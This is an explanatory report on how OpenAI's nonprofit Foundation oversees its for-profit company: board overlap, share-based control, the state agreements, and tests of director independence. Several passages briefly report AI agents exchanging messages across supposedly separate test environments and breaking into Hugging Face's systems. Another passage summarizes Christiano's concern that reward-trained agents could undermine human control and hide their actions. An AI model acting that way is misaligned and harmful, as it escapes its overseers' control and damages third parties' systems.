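# Independence of OpenAI Foundation directors from the company they oversee

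## What are OpenAI's two boards, and who sits on them?

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, consists of two organisations, each with its own board of directors. The OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation) is a Delaware nonprofit that was named OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025; official documents often call it "NFP". OpenAI Group PBC (the company) is the for-profit business that builds and sells OpenAI's models. The Foundation controls the company, mainly through its right to choose the company's directors. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, are also voting members of the company's board. These nine are the dual directors. The other two, the foundation-only directors, attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

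OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether people who sit on both boards can oversee the company independently. The disagreement is partly about the law and partly about the people involved, so this section describes the Foundation's powers over the company and then the directors who exercise them.

### Two bodies with one mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the valuable work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to help it grow, and for six years the nonprofit's board governed both. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group of lawyers, AI-policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee, describes this as management-level control, with the nonprofit responsible for the entire business.

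In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending that arrangement. A new for-profit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit, as a minority shareholder, would have hired its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The plan would have separated the two bodies, but the charity would have lost control of the business. After nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, OpenAI kept the charity in charge. The resulting recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025 and turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside stockholders' interests.

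Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said she wanted the safety mission to come ahead of the company's financial interests, the nonprofit to keep control, and the transaction to treat the nonprofit fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology (Delaware News, 2025). She and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, made OpenAI give the company the same mission as the Foundation. The California terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the parties signed on 27 October. This report calls it the California memorandum.

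The Foundation and the company have the same mission, but their directors have different duties. The Foundation's directors owe their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care, to the Foundation, its mission and the public it serves. The company's directors may weigh the mission against stockholders' returns on most matters, but on safety and security the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter, filed in Delaware) allows them to consider only the mission. Someone who sits on both boards therefore owes both sets of duties, which coincide on safety questions but can differ on others.

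The Foundation also held 26 percent of the company at closing, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the value of the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026.

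Whether 26 percent was a fair exchange is disputed. OpenAI had previously capped its investors' profits and reserved everything above the caps for the nonprofit. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the caps are gone and every shareholder, including the Foundation, now holds ordinary equity that grows in proportion. The same article cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. OpenAI responds that the Foundation's board was advised by independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has not disclosed the full economics of the warrant or the details of the old caps.

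The stake also gives the Foundation's directors a financial reason to want the company to grow. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presented this as a strength in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), writing that the more the company succeeds, the more the charity will have for its philanthropy. Not For Private Gain worried in its 2025 statement that the warrant rewards speed when caution might serve the public better, and that this could influence decisions about releasing models. Both descriptions are accurate, and the incentive would exist even if no director sat on both boards.

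### Class N shares and the power over directors

The Foundation holds 26 percent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. Its control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, which only the Foundation holds and which carries the right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI says on its website that the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board and "can replace directors at any time".

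The agreements with the attorneys general are more exact. Paragraph 2 of the California memorandum gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, but omits "sole" when it gives the board "the power and authority" to remove them. Delaware's release makes the same distinction.

The omission matters because the company's shareholders can also remove directors. Citing Article V, paragraph 3 of the certificate of incorporation, Not For Private Gain reports that shareholders can remove a director with two-thirds of the vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than one-third of the board in any twelve months. The group opposed the restructuring and has an interest in showing its weak points, but its citation can be checked, and OpenAI's shorter description doesn't contradict it.

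The closing percentages give a rough idea of how real this power is, assuming each ordinary share carries one vote. The Foundation's 26 percent could not block a removal alone, since that would take more than a third of the votes. But if the Foundation voted against one, the other holders would need about 67 of their 74 percentage points, or nine in ten of their votes. Microsoft and the Foundation together could stop any attempt, because everyone else held only 47 percent. New share issues can change these figures, and the Foundation's stake would shrink if it did not take part.

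The company's board has nine voting directors, so shareholders could remove at most three a year. The Foundation would choose their replacements. Not For Private Gain still says the provision weakens the Foundation's control, since investors could use it against directors they think are too devoted to the mission. The group also concedes that a board vote is much easier to arrange than a shareholder vote, which makes the Foundation's removal power the more practical of the two.

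Removing a director is different from dismissing the chief executive. Two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors must agree to dismiss him, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a newsletter's summary of court papers.

The Class N shares also carry vetoes. Under paragraph 7 of the California memorandum the company needs the Foundation's prior written approval to do any of the following:

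- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its charter that states the mission;
- sell the business or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other stock that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for certain issues of Class B stock;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

All of this lasts only as long as the Foundation keeps the shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give them up. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or an amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights. The attorney general may then hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. Paragraph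 19, which sets the notice period, gives the attorney general no power to refuse, so an attorney general who objected would have to rely on general charity law or go to court over the agreement.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held its Class N shares and that the company had not amended its charter since the restructuring. The group asked OpenAI to confirm that the powers would survive a stock market listing. According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), OpenAI had filed confidentially that June to go public.

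The value of Class N shares to the charity depends on who its directors are, because the shares can protect a board as well as a mission. Founders of ordinary companies often use similar stock to keep control against outside investors. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers for its nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. The group concludes that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal first to the company, the shares would mainly strengthen those directors against large investors such as Microsoft.

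### The directors

The Foundation's board manages its affairs more directly than most boards do, because the charity has only recently begun to hire. OpenAI announced a search for an executive director in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain reported in September that the Foundation still had no chief executive. By then the Foundation had hired a finance chief, a director of operations and heads for its grant programmes.

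The table lists every director as of December 2026. The most recent recorded change was Paul Christiano's appointment in September. Joining dates are for the Foundation's board, which was the board of OpenAI, Inc. before the recapitalization. The company's present board dates from October 2025.

| Director | Position or background | Joined | Foundation board | Company board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
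| Bret Taylor | Head of the AI start-up Sierra; former co-chief executive of Salesforce | November 2023 | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 2015; returned March 2024 | Director | Voting director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | 2018 | Director | Voting director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Oncologist; former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Director | Voting director |
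| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Director | Voting director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | Director | Voting director |
| Zico Kolter | Head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 | Director | Non-voting observer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners, now part of BlackRock | January 2025 | Director | Voting director |
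| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | July 2026 | Director | Voting director |
| Robin Vince | Chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY | July 2026 | Director | Voting director |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher; founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2026 | Director | Non-voting observer |

Almost all of these people joined after November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him within days. Fan and Nguyen's law journal article on the episode lists the other directors at the time as Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and D'Angelo. Of those five, only D'Angelo still holds a seat. Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

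At the recapitalization, OpenAI put every sitting Foundation director except Kolter on the company's board. It says on its website that it did this so the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success would advance together, without "fragmented governance". The attorneys general insisted on Kolter's exclusion. He chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and the California memorandum bars the committee's chair from being a director of the company.

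Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. The OpenAI Foundation described them as leaders who had used technology to reshape financial services, and also cited their philanthropic work. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for a listing that could come as early as 2027. The two explanations are compatible, though the second concerns the company's needs more than the charity's. Both men run businesses that buy OpenAI's products, and a later section discusses how this bears on their independence.

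Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation's announcement said he would join the Foundation's board and be "a non-voting observer" at the company. The table follows the Foundation's account, which is more authoritative because the Foundation appoints both boards. If Christiano were a voting director of the company, he would be the tenth director with a vote on both boards, and Kolter would still be the only one who votes only on the Foundation's board. The attorneys general required a second foundation-only director within a year of the recapitalization, and the next section examines whether OpenAI met that condition.

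Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. When he was appointed, he was a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models.

### How the overlap has changed

At closing the Foundation had a ninth director, the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers. He was also a dual director, because OpenAI put everyone but Kolter on both boards. He left in November 2025. The next table follows the count from there. Its last column shows how many dual directors' votes a Foundation motion would need to pass if every director voted, a simple majority decided and all the foundation-only directors were in favour.

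| Date | Foundation directors | Dual directors | Dual share | Dual votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025, at closing | 9 | 8 | 89% | 4 |
| November 2025, after Summers left | 8 | 7 | 88% | 4 |
| July 2026, after Vélez and Vince joined | 10 | 9 | 90% | 5 |
| 9 September 2026, after Christiano joined | 11 | 9 | 82% | 4 |

The share of Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board is at its lowest since the recapitalization, but only because the Foundation's board has grown. None of these dual directors has moved to serving on the Foundation's board alone, and there are two more of them than in the spring of 2026. Christiano's arrival only reversed the effect of the July appointments on the voting arithmetic. The two foundation-only directors can raise a matter, argue it and record their dissent. To remove a company director or refuse a consent against the company's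 wishes, they would need at least four dual directors to vote against the company board on which they also sit.

All nine of the company's voting directors are also voting directors of the Foundation. This keeps out directors who answer only to investors, an advantage that critics of the arrangement seldom mention. It also means that the company's board has no voting member without a second role.

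### The Safety and Security Committee

Part of the Foundation's control comes through its board's Safety and Security Committee and does not depend on hiring or removing directors. The committee covers all of OpenAI, including the company. A written resolution of the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024, gives it the task of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" used in developing and deploying models. In the California memorandum, OpenAI agreed to back this with a contract between the Foundation and the company, giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

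The committee can require the company to adopt safeguards, and it can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorney general must receive advance notice of any material change to these powers. The exact reach of the powers is not public, since OpenAI has published neither the 2024 resolution nor the contract and has not said which decisions it counts as matters of safety and security.

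Four members of the committee are publicly identifiable. Kolter is the chair. A June 2026 Inside Philanthropy article, written with assistance from AI, also lists D'Angelo and Nakasone, who are both dual directors. Christiano joined in September. The article does not present its list as complete, so there may be other members. Not For Private Gain describes the committee as made up entirely of part-time board members. If that is right, any other member must be a dual director, because Kolter and Christiano are the only directors who are not. Dual directors would then hold at least half the seats.

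The memorandum bars only the committee's chair from the company's board, so the Foundation may fill every other seat on the committee with dual directors. It also lets the chair, Kolter, attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receive everything regularly sent to the company's directors, plus any additional information they get on AI safety and security. It does not extend these rights to other committee members who lack a vote at the company. Christiano's access as an observer rests on the Foundation's announcement, which does not specify what he may attend or read.

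## How many directors must serve only the Foundation, and has OpenAI complied?

At least two of the Foundation's directors must stay off the company's board. California and Delaware both made this a condition of the recapitalization and gave OpenAI a year to meet it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, already qualified, so OpenAI needed one more person. The Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline of 28 October. That meets the condition as Delaware announced it. California's version adds the word "current", and on a strict reading of that word OpenAI missed the deadline.

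### How the states arrived at two

Board overlap was hardly an issue while OpenAI planned to separate the charity from the business. It became pressing in May 2025, when OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in control, because the states then had to consider who would run the charity.

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024. She retained independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser, and coordinated with Bonta's office, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* reports that the outside lawyers, from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, supported Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, in the talks. A spokesman for Jennings told the newspaper that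 states seldom intervene at this level and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half and negotiated extensively.

OpenAI gave California notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025, and the parties signed on 27 October. Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, one of the group's operating companies, signed for the nonprofit. Corporate groups often let one lawyer sign for several entities, but here the nonprofit was promising some separation from the business its signatory worked for.

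The states accepted an almost complete overlap between the Foundation's and the company's boards at closing and asked for a small reduction within a year. Delaware's announcement gives no reason for choosing two as the number of directors who must serve only the Foundation.

### The chair's seat

Paragraph 10 of the California Attorney General's memorandum bars the chair of the Safety and Security Committee from the company's board, so the chair fills one of the two Foundation-only seats. The paragraph names Kolter as chair at closing, but the bar also applies to his successors. Christiano is the only other current director who could become chair without first leaving the company's board. If Kolter left the Foundation and Christiano replaced him as chair, the Foundation would again be one director short.

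The chair's right to observe the company's meetings has no exception for closed sessions, and Delaware's terms match California's. Paragraph 10 does not give the chair a right to speak at these meetings or add agenda items.

A more serious limit is that the chair is entitled only to what the company's directors receive, so paragraph 10 does not help him find a problem that managers keep from the company's board. In May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents in supposedly separate test environments were exchanging messages, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish from public information whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

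### The second seat in two versions

The two states worded the condition for the other seat differently. The table compares paragraph 14 of the California memorandum with the condition in Delaware's announcement.

| | California, paragraph 14 | Delaware's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Within one year of the recapitalization | Within one year of the recapitalization |
| Number | "at least one", in addition to the committee's chair | "at least two", including the committee's chair |
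| Who counts | A "current NFP director" | "directors" on the Foundation's board |
| What they must do | "serve only on the NFP Board" | "not serve on the PBC Board" |

The numbers are equivalent. The last row could matter for Christiano, because he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, and someone might argue that he does not "serve only" the Foundation. But Kolter has the same observer status, and paragraph 14 of the memorandum calls for a further director "in addition to" him, which makes sense only if he already counts as serving the Foundation alone. So observing the company's board does not count as serving on it.

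Christiano therefore meets the condition as Delaware announced it. The announcement summarises the longer Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement), whose paragraph 12 is the binding text. Not For Private Gain cites paragraph 12 and California's paragraph 14 as a single commitment, and the two agreements share much of their wording elsewhere. If paragraph 12 also contains the word "current", the doubt about California's text applies in Delaware too.

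### What "current" could mean

"Current" could refer to 27 October 2025, when the parties signed, or to the date on which someone checks whether OpenAI has complied.

Under the strict reading, only the nine people who were Foundation directors at signing count. One of the eight who sat on both boards from closing would therefore have had to leave the company's board and stay on the Foundation's, and none did. Christiano does not count, because he joined the Foundation's board almost a year after the signing.

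The rest of the California memorandum gives this reading some support. Paragraph 3 protects the mission "as currently codified" in the nonprofit's charter, and paragraph 9 preserves the committee's approval right "consistent with current practice". Both phrases refer to how things stood in October 2025. Courts also prefer to give every word in an agreement some effect, and the looser reading gives "current" none, since only a sitting director can serve on a board. The strict reading also has a sensible purpose, because it would have taken someone off the company's board, whereas a new appointment leaves every existing dual director in place.

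On the looser reading, any Foundation director counts. Paragraph 14 says what will be true "within one year", so by current directors it may mean those in office when the year ends. A new director also serves the rule's aim at least as well as a dual director who leaves the company's board, since the latter would oversee decisions he or she had helped make there. California coordinated with Delaware, whose announcement does not limit which directors count.

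The behaviour of OpenAI's critics also supports the looser reading. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to appoint a new, independent director as the second foundation-only member, and it has paraphrased paragraph 14 without the word "current". The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that graded OpenAI on the first anniversary of the agreements, concluded that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, "but just barely". Both had reason to allege a breach if they thought they could show one.

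The strict reading fits the words better, but the looser one fits the rule's purpose and how people have treated it since. A judge who found the paragraph ambiguous would probably lean towards the looser reading, particularly if Bonta's office had already accepted the appointment. OpenAI could not easily rely on an unwritten understanding from the negotiations, because under paragraph 25 the document contains all the terms and no other understandings bind the parties.

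Neither attorney general appears to have said publicly whether OpenAI has complied. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation described the appointment as building on the structure created in October 2025, including the commitments made to the two states, but did not claim that the appointment fulfilled paragraph 14. Bonta's office may have settled the question with OpenAI privately, since the memorandum does not require either side to publish such a decision.

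The choice of reading makes little difference to the votes. If OpenAI had moved one dual director off the company's board instead of appointing Christiano, the two foundation-only directors would still have needed four dual directors to carry a motion. Who fills the seat matters more, and OpenAI chose someone who had publicly doubted that the industry's safeguards were adequate.

### Christiano's reasons, and the replies

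Christiano (2026) gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on the day of the announcement. He wrote that rapid progress in AI could lead to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without human help, which could compress years of progress into months, and that training agents to maximize reward could lead them to undermine human control and hide what they are doing. He believes recent incidents show that this danger is no longer only theoretical. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and described the figures as subjective beliefs.

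He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if the company "rises to the occasion". He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify. He was also encouraged, he said, that the committee's other members and the rest of the board took these issues seriously.

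AI safety researchers and others who follow the field discussed the statement publicly at length. One researcher, who had also worked with OpenAI, was disappointed and said that association with the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to act with less integrity. This researcher resigned from Constellation, an AI safety group where Christiano's thinking is influential. Someone else replied that it was reasonable for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice to join powerful institutions while others stayed fully independent. Another participant considered technical work at OpenAI unethical but thought this role defensible, and trusted Christiano to leave and explain why if it proved useless.

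Participants also asked what he could do once he was there. One wanted to know whether the Foundation could hire safety researchers. Another doubted that power over releases would prevent the worst outcomes, because they thought most of the danger came from training models and running them internally. That participant may have underrated the committee, whose remit covers developing models as well as releasing them.

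Others asked about his earlier years at OpenAI, and one reader raised the agreement that barred departing employees from disparaging the company. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement, disputed the reader's account of its legal and practical effect, and said he held no OpenAI equity. He is keeping his government post, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters.

Paragraph 14 restricts only which boards a person sits on. It sets no test on any of these points, so a candidate with much closer ties to the company would also have qualified.

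### What the condition leaves out

Neither state required a majority, or any fixed share, of directors to serve only the Foundation. Two such directors would have been 22 percent of the nine-member board at closing. They are 18 percent of the present board of eleven, and the share would fall further if the Foundation added more dual directors, which the condition does not prevent.

The condition also sets no term of office for foundation-only directors and does not protect them from removal. It does not specify whether, or how soon, the Foundation must replace one who resigns or dies. The state could argue that "will serve" creates a lasting duty, since the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing. OpenAI could answer that it only had to meet the condition within a year, and did. A sentence requiring two such directors at all times would have removed the doubt.

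The Foundation chose to give Christiano a committee seat and observer status, but the condition requires neither, so the Foundation could appoint a successor without them. The second director also doesn't have to be independent of the company's management, because the memorandum's rule on independent directors applies to the company's board, not the Foundation's.

Critics objected from the start that two was too few. In its statement of November 2025, Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart, but considered the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter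 has since testified that his committee formally requested delays to two model releases, which weakens Weissman's claim, at least for safety decisions.

In September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain listed the condition as "to be determined". It noted that OpenAI had let ten months pass and that its two most recent appointments were both dual directors. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published after he joined, judged that the Foundation had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", and suggested that the timing was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack.

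The suspicion about timing is hard to test. A deadline in late October is enough to explain an appointment in September, and the attack may well have influenced whom the Foundation chose. The choice matches the critics' 2025 request for a new director with expertise in the safety decisions that the Foundation can veto.

OpenAI's strongest defence is that the states set the minimum. Attorneys general Jennings and Bonta negotiated for about a year with their own advisers and could have held out for more, but they accepted a minimum of two directors who serve only the Foundation. The critics' complaint is therefore partly with the attorneys general. The critics would reply that the agreements exist to keep the charity in real control, and that OpenAI is free to do more than the agreements require.

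### How the states can enforce it

California relies mostly on regular contact. Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must help set an agenda and provide timely information about its operations and progress towards the mission. The paragraph does not require a foundation-only director to attend, so the state could hear about the Foundation's oversight entirely from people who also sit on the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain, nothing about the frequency or content of these meetings is public.

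The 21-day notices are of little use here because paragraph 19 does not require them for changes to the membership of either board. The Foundation could lose a foundation-only director, or add several dual ones, without warning the state. Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two agreements shows that Delaware's list of matters requiring notice is nearly the same as California's, although Delaware's announcement promises notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which sounds broader.

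Under paragraph 24, disputes between the parties go to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction both have accepted. The memorandum sets no fine, no deadline for fixing a breach and no automatic consequence. A missing director causes the state no obvious financial loss, so the natural remedy would be an order requiring the Foundation to appoint someone or to move a dual director off the company's board. The terms apply only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so critics probably can't sue under them.

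Bonta relied on the commitments in the memorandum when he agreed not to object to the recapitalization, and he reserved all his other rights. He could make the more drastic claim that a serious breach removed the basis for that agreement, but a court would be very unlikely to unwind the restructuring of a company this large over one improperly filled board seat.

Both attorneys general also keep their general powers over charities, independent of the agreements. For instance, they could act if the Foundation's directors breached their duties by failing to remove company directors who were undermining the mission. Jennings said after the recapitalization that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

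On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over a separate matter, the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The reported claims are public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, and they concern the company's conduct rather than who sat on its board. Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, which is the kind of failure the foundation-only directors are supposed to notice.

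## Are the directors independent, and by whose test?

Paragraph 15 of the California memorandum, which is separate from its rule on foundation-only seats, requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning free of jobs and outside interests that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI describes all its directors except Altman as independent. That is probably right under the rules that bind it today, because they don't count employees as independent and leave nearly everything else to the company's board. The claim is harder to support under other standards, because six of the company's nine voting directors, counting Altman, have a business connection to OpenAI or its industry, and all nine also sit on the Foundation's board.

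### The tests

Five definitions of independence bear on OpenAI's directors. They differ in who applies them as much as in what they exclude.

| Test | Who applies it | Whom it excludes | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California memorandum, paragraph 15 | The company's board | Employees, and anyone whose relationships or interests the board thinks could compromise their judgment | Now, to a majority of the company's board |
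| Form 990, the charity tax return | The Foundation | Staff of any OpenAI entity, and directors with sizeable contracts with OpenAI, whether personally or through relatives or companies they control | Every year, for disclosure only |
| Stock exchange rules | The company's board, within fixed limits | Recent staff, and executives of firms that do a large amount of business with the company | After a listing |
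| Delaware's "disinterested director" | The company's board, then a court | Anyone with a material personal stake in a decision, or close ties to someone who has one | Decision by decision |
| Serving only the Foundation | The two attorneys general | Every voting director of the company | Now, to at least two Foundation directors |

*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the key words of paragraph 15. An independent director cannot be an employee and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The company's board decides who meets this test, so a director it accepts is independent under the agreement, even if an outsider would disagree. Bonta could challenge a finding that no reasonable board would make, but he would struggle to overturn one merely because he disagreed with it.

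Boards commonly judge whether their own members are independent, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both rely on this method. But the exchanges also set fixed limits that a board can't waive, and US securities rules make listed companies name their independent directors every year. Paragraph 15 sets no such limits, and OpenAI does not yet have to make those disclosures. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to clarify which of the company's directors it counts as independent, and by what standard.

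OpenAI's website doesn't answer that question. At the time of the recapitalization, its structure page listed all eight of the nonprofit's directors other than Altman as independent. Paragraph 15 concerns the company's board, where Kolter, one of the eight, has no vote.

### What the Foundation reported to the tax authorities

The most detailed public statement about the directors' independence comes from Form 990, the annual return that American charities file with the Internal Revenue Service. Under the form's instructions, a director is independent only if he or she meets all of these conditions throughout the year:

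- The charity and its related organisations did not pay the director as an officer or employee.
- The director earned no more than $10,000 from them as a contractor, leaving aside reasonable pay for serving on the board.
- Neither the director nor a relative had a transaction with them large enough to need reporting.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, reports nine voting directors at the end of the year and counts eight as independent, without naming the eight. Altman's paid post disqualifies him, so they must be Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Nakasone, Kolter, Summers and Fidji Simo, who was then running the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The count was correct for 2024, but in May 2025 OpenAI announced that Simo would join its management as chief executive of applications.

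The Foundation also reported no business relationships among its directors and officers, and no reportable transactions with them. The first answer covers only dealings between the directors themselves, such as one employing another. The second covers only transactions with the charity, but customers of OpenAI's models sign contracts with its operating companies. Sierra or Quora could therefore have spent millions on OpenAI's models in 2024 without changing either answer.

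The count of independent directors takes account of contracts with related organisations. But it includes contracts with a director's business only if directors and their relatives control more than 35 percent of that business, so a chief executive with a small shareholding can run a major customer and still count as independent.

The return has several other answers that bear on independence:

- The Foundation's only legal members are its directors, who elect the directors. No outside body checks whether a candidate is independent.
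- Directors must disclose potential conflicts and complete a form every year. The board's Audit Committee administers the conflict-of-interest policy, which the Foundation does not publish.
- The Foundation had no written policy on joint ventures with its for-profit subsidiaries. It relied on its control of them, and on a rule that their contracts with the charity be at arm's length or better for the charity.

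The Foundation's board had eight members at the end of 2025, so the same method would give seven independent directors for that year. The answer on business relationships should change, however, because the form's instructions treat two people as having a business relationship if both are directors of the same business, as all the dual directors have been since 28 October 2025. They would still count as independent, because independence is a separate question on the form.

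The Foundation became far richer over the same period. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides its year-end 2025 holdings into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. A year earlier, the charity had reported net assets of $14 million, which excluded its claim on the business's future profits.

### Pay and equity

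OpenAI's for-profit companies paid all nine directors in 2024, while the charity paid them nothing. Summers received $143,702, and Taylor, D'Angelo and Desmond-Hellmann received $140,000 each. Seligman and Simo received $127,500 each, Nakasone $99,030 and Kolter $53,494. Altman's salary was $65,638. The eight outside directors together received $971,226. OpenAI estimated that each worked five hours a week on the charity's affairs, so a director who served the whole year for $140,000 received about $540 an hour.

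Under both the tax test and the exchange rules, ordinary directors' fees don't make someone less independent. The amounts are also modest compared with the more than $300,000 a year that large listed American companies typically pay directors. Charging the fees to the business is defensible because it leaves the charity more money for grants, but the charity had $14 million in cash and could have paid the directors itself. Kolter's pay is the most awkward example, because he chaired the committee that can stop a model's release and his fees came from the organisations whose releases he reviewed. The return covers the year before the recapitalization, so it doesn't show who pays the two foundation-only directors now.

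Equity is harder to trace. According to the return, three people on its list of current and former directors and officers held profits interests in a related organisation in 2024, but it does not name them. A profits interest pays out only if the business gains value after the grant, and these generally depended on the holder continuing to work there. The return gives individual pay breakdowns for exactly three people: Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, both former directors, and Chris Clark, the treasurer and secretary. They are the most likely holders because all three had worked for the business, but the match may be a coincidence, since the form requires those breakdowns for reasons unrelated to equity.

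In 2023 OpenAI stated on its website that its independent directors held no equity. Christiano has said the same of himself. Nothing in the 2024 return contradicts the claim for the outside directors, but the return predates the company's conversion to ordinary stock.

The question will matter more if the company lists its shares. Listed companies usually pay directors partly in stock, and the New York Stock Exchange doesn't regard even a large shareholding as a bar to independence, because it is concerned with independence from management and shares give directors a reason to watch management closely. But the dual directors also have duties to a charity that may need to slow the company down, and owning shares would give them a personal interest in the company's share price.

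### The directors' business ties

Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells customer-service agents that run on language models from OpenAI and other developers. He was already chairing OpenAI's board when Sierra launched publicly in February 2024. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, which has offered chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals through a single subscription since 2023. Both companies buy from OpenAI and compete with some of its products.

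Ogunlesi's connection to OpenAI is through investment in the data centres and power plants that AI developers need. In September 2024 his firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, joined BlackRock, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX in a partnership to finance them. He joined OpenAI's board four months later. In October 2025 the partnership, MGX and his firm agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Microsoft and MGX own shares in OpenAI. The partnership could profit from the growth of AI even without a contract with OpenAI.

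Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that Vélez's Nubank and Vince's BNY are significant enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website, and said this "may create conflicts of interest". Neither the group nor OpenAI has said how much the contracts are worth.

The tax test would treat the two men differently. Vince runs BNY but owns a tiny part of it, so the bank's contracts don't count against him. Vélez's founder shares gave him about three-quarters of the votes in Nubank's parent company when it listed in 2021. If he still has more than 35 percent of the votes, a contract worth over $100,000 a year between Nubank and OpenAI could mean he no longer counts as independent on the Foundation's return for 2026.

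Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Nakasone have no comparable business tie that is publicly known.

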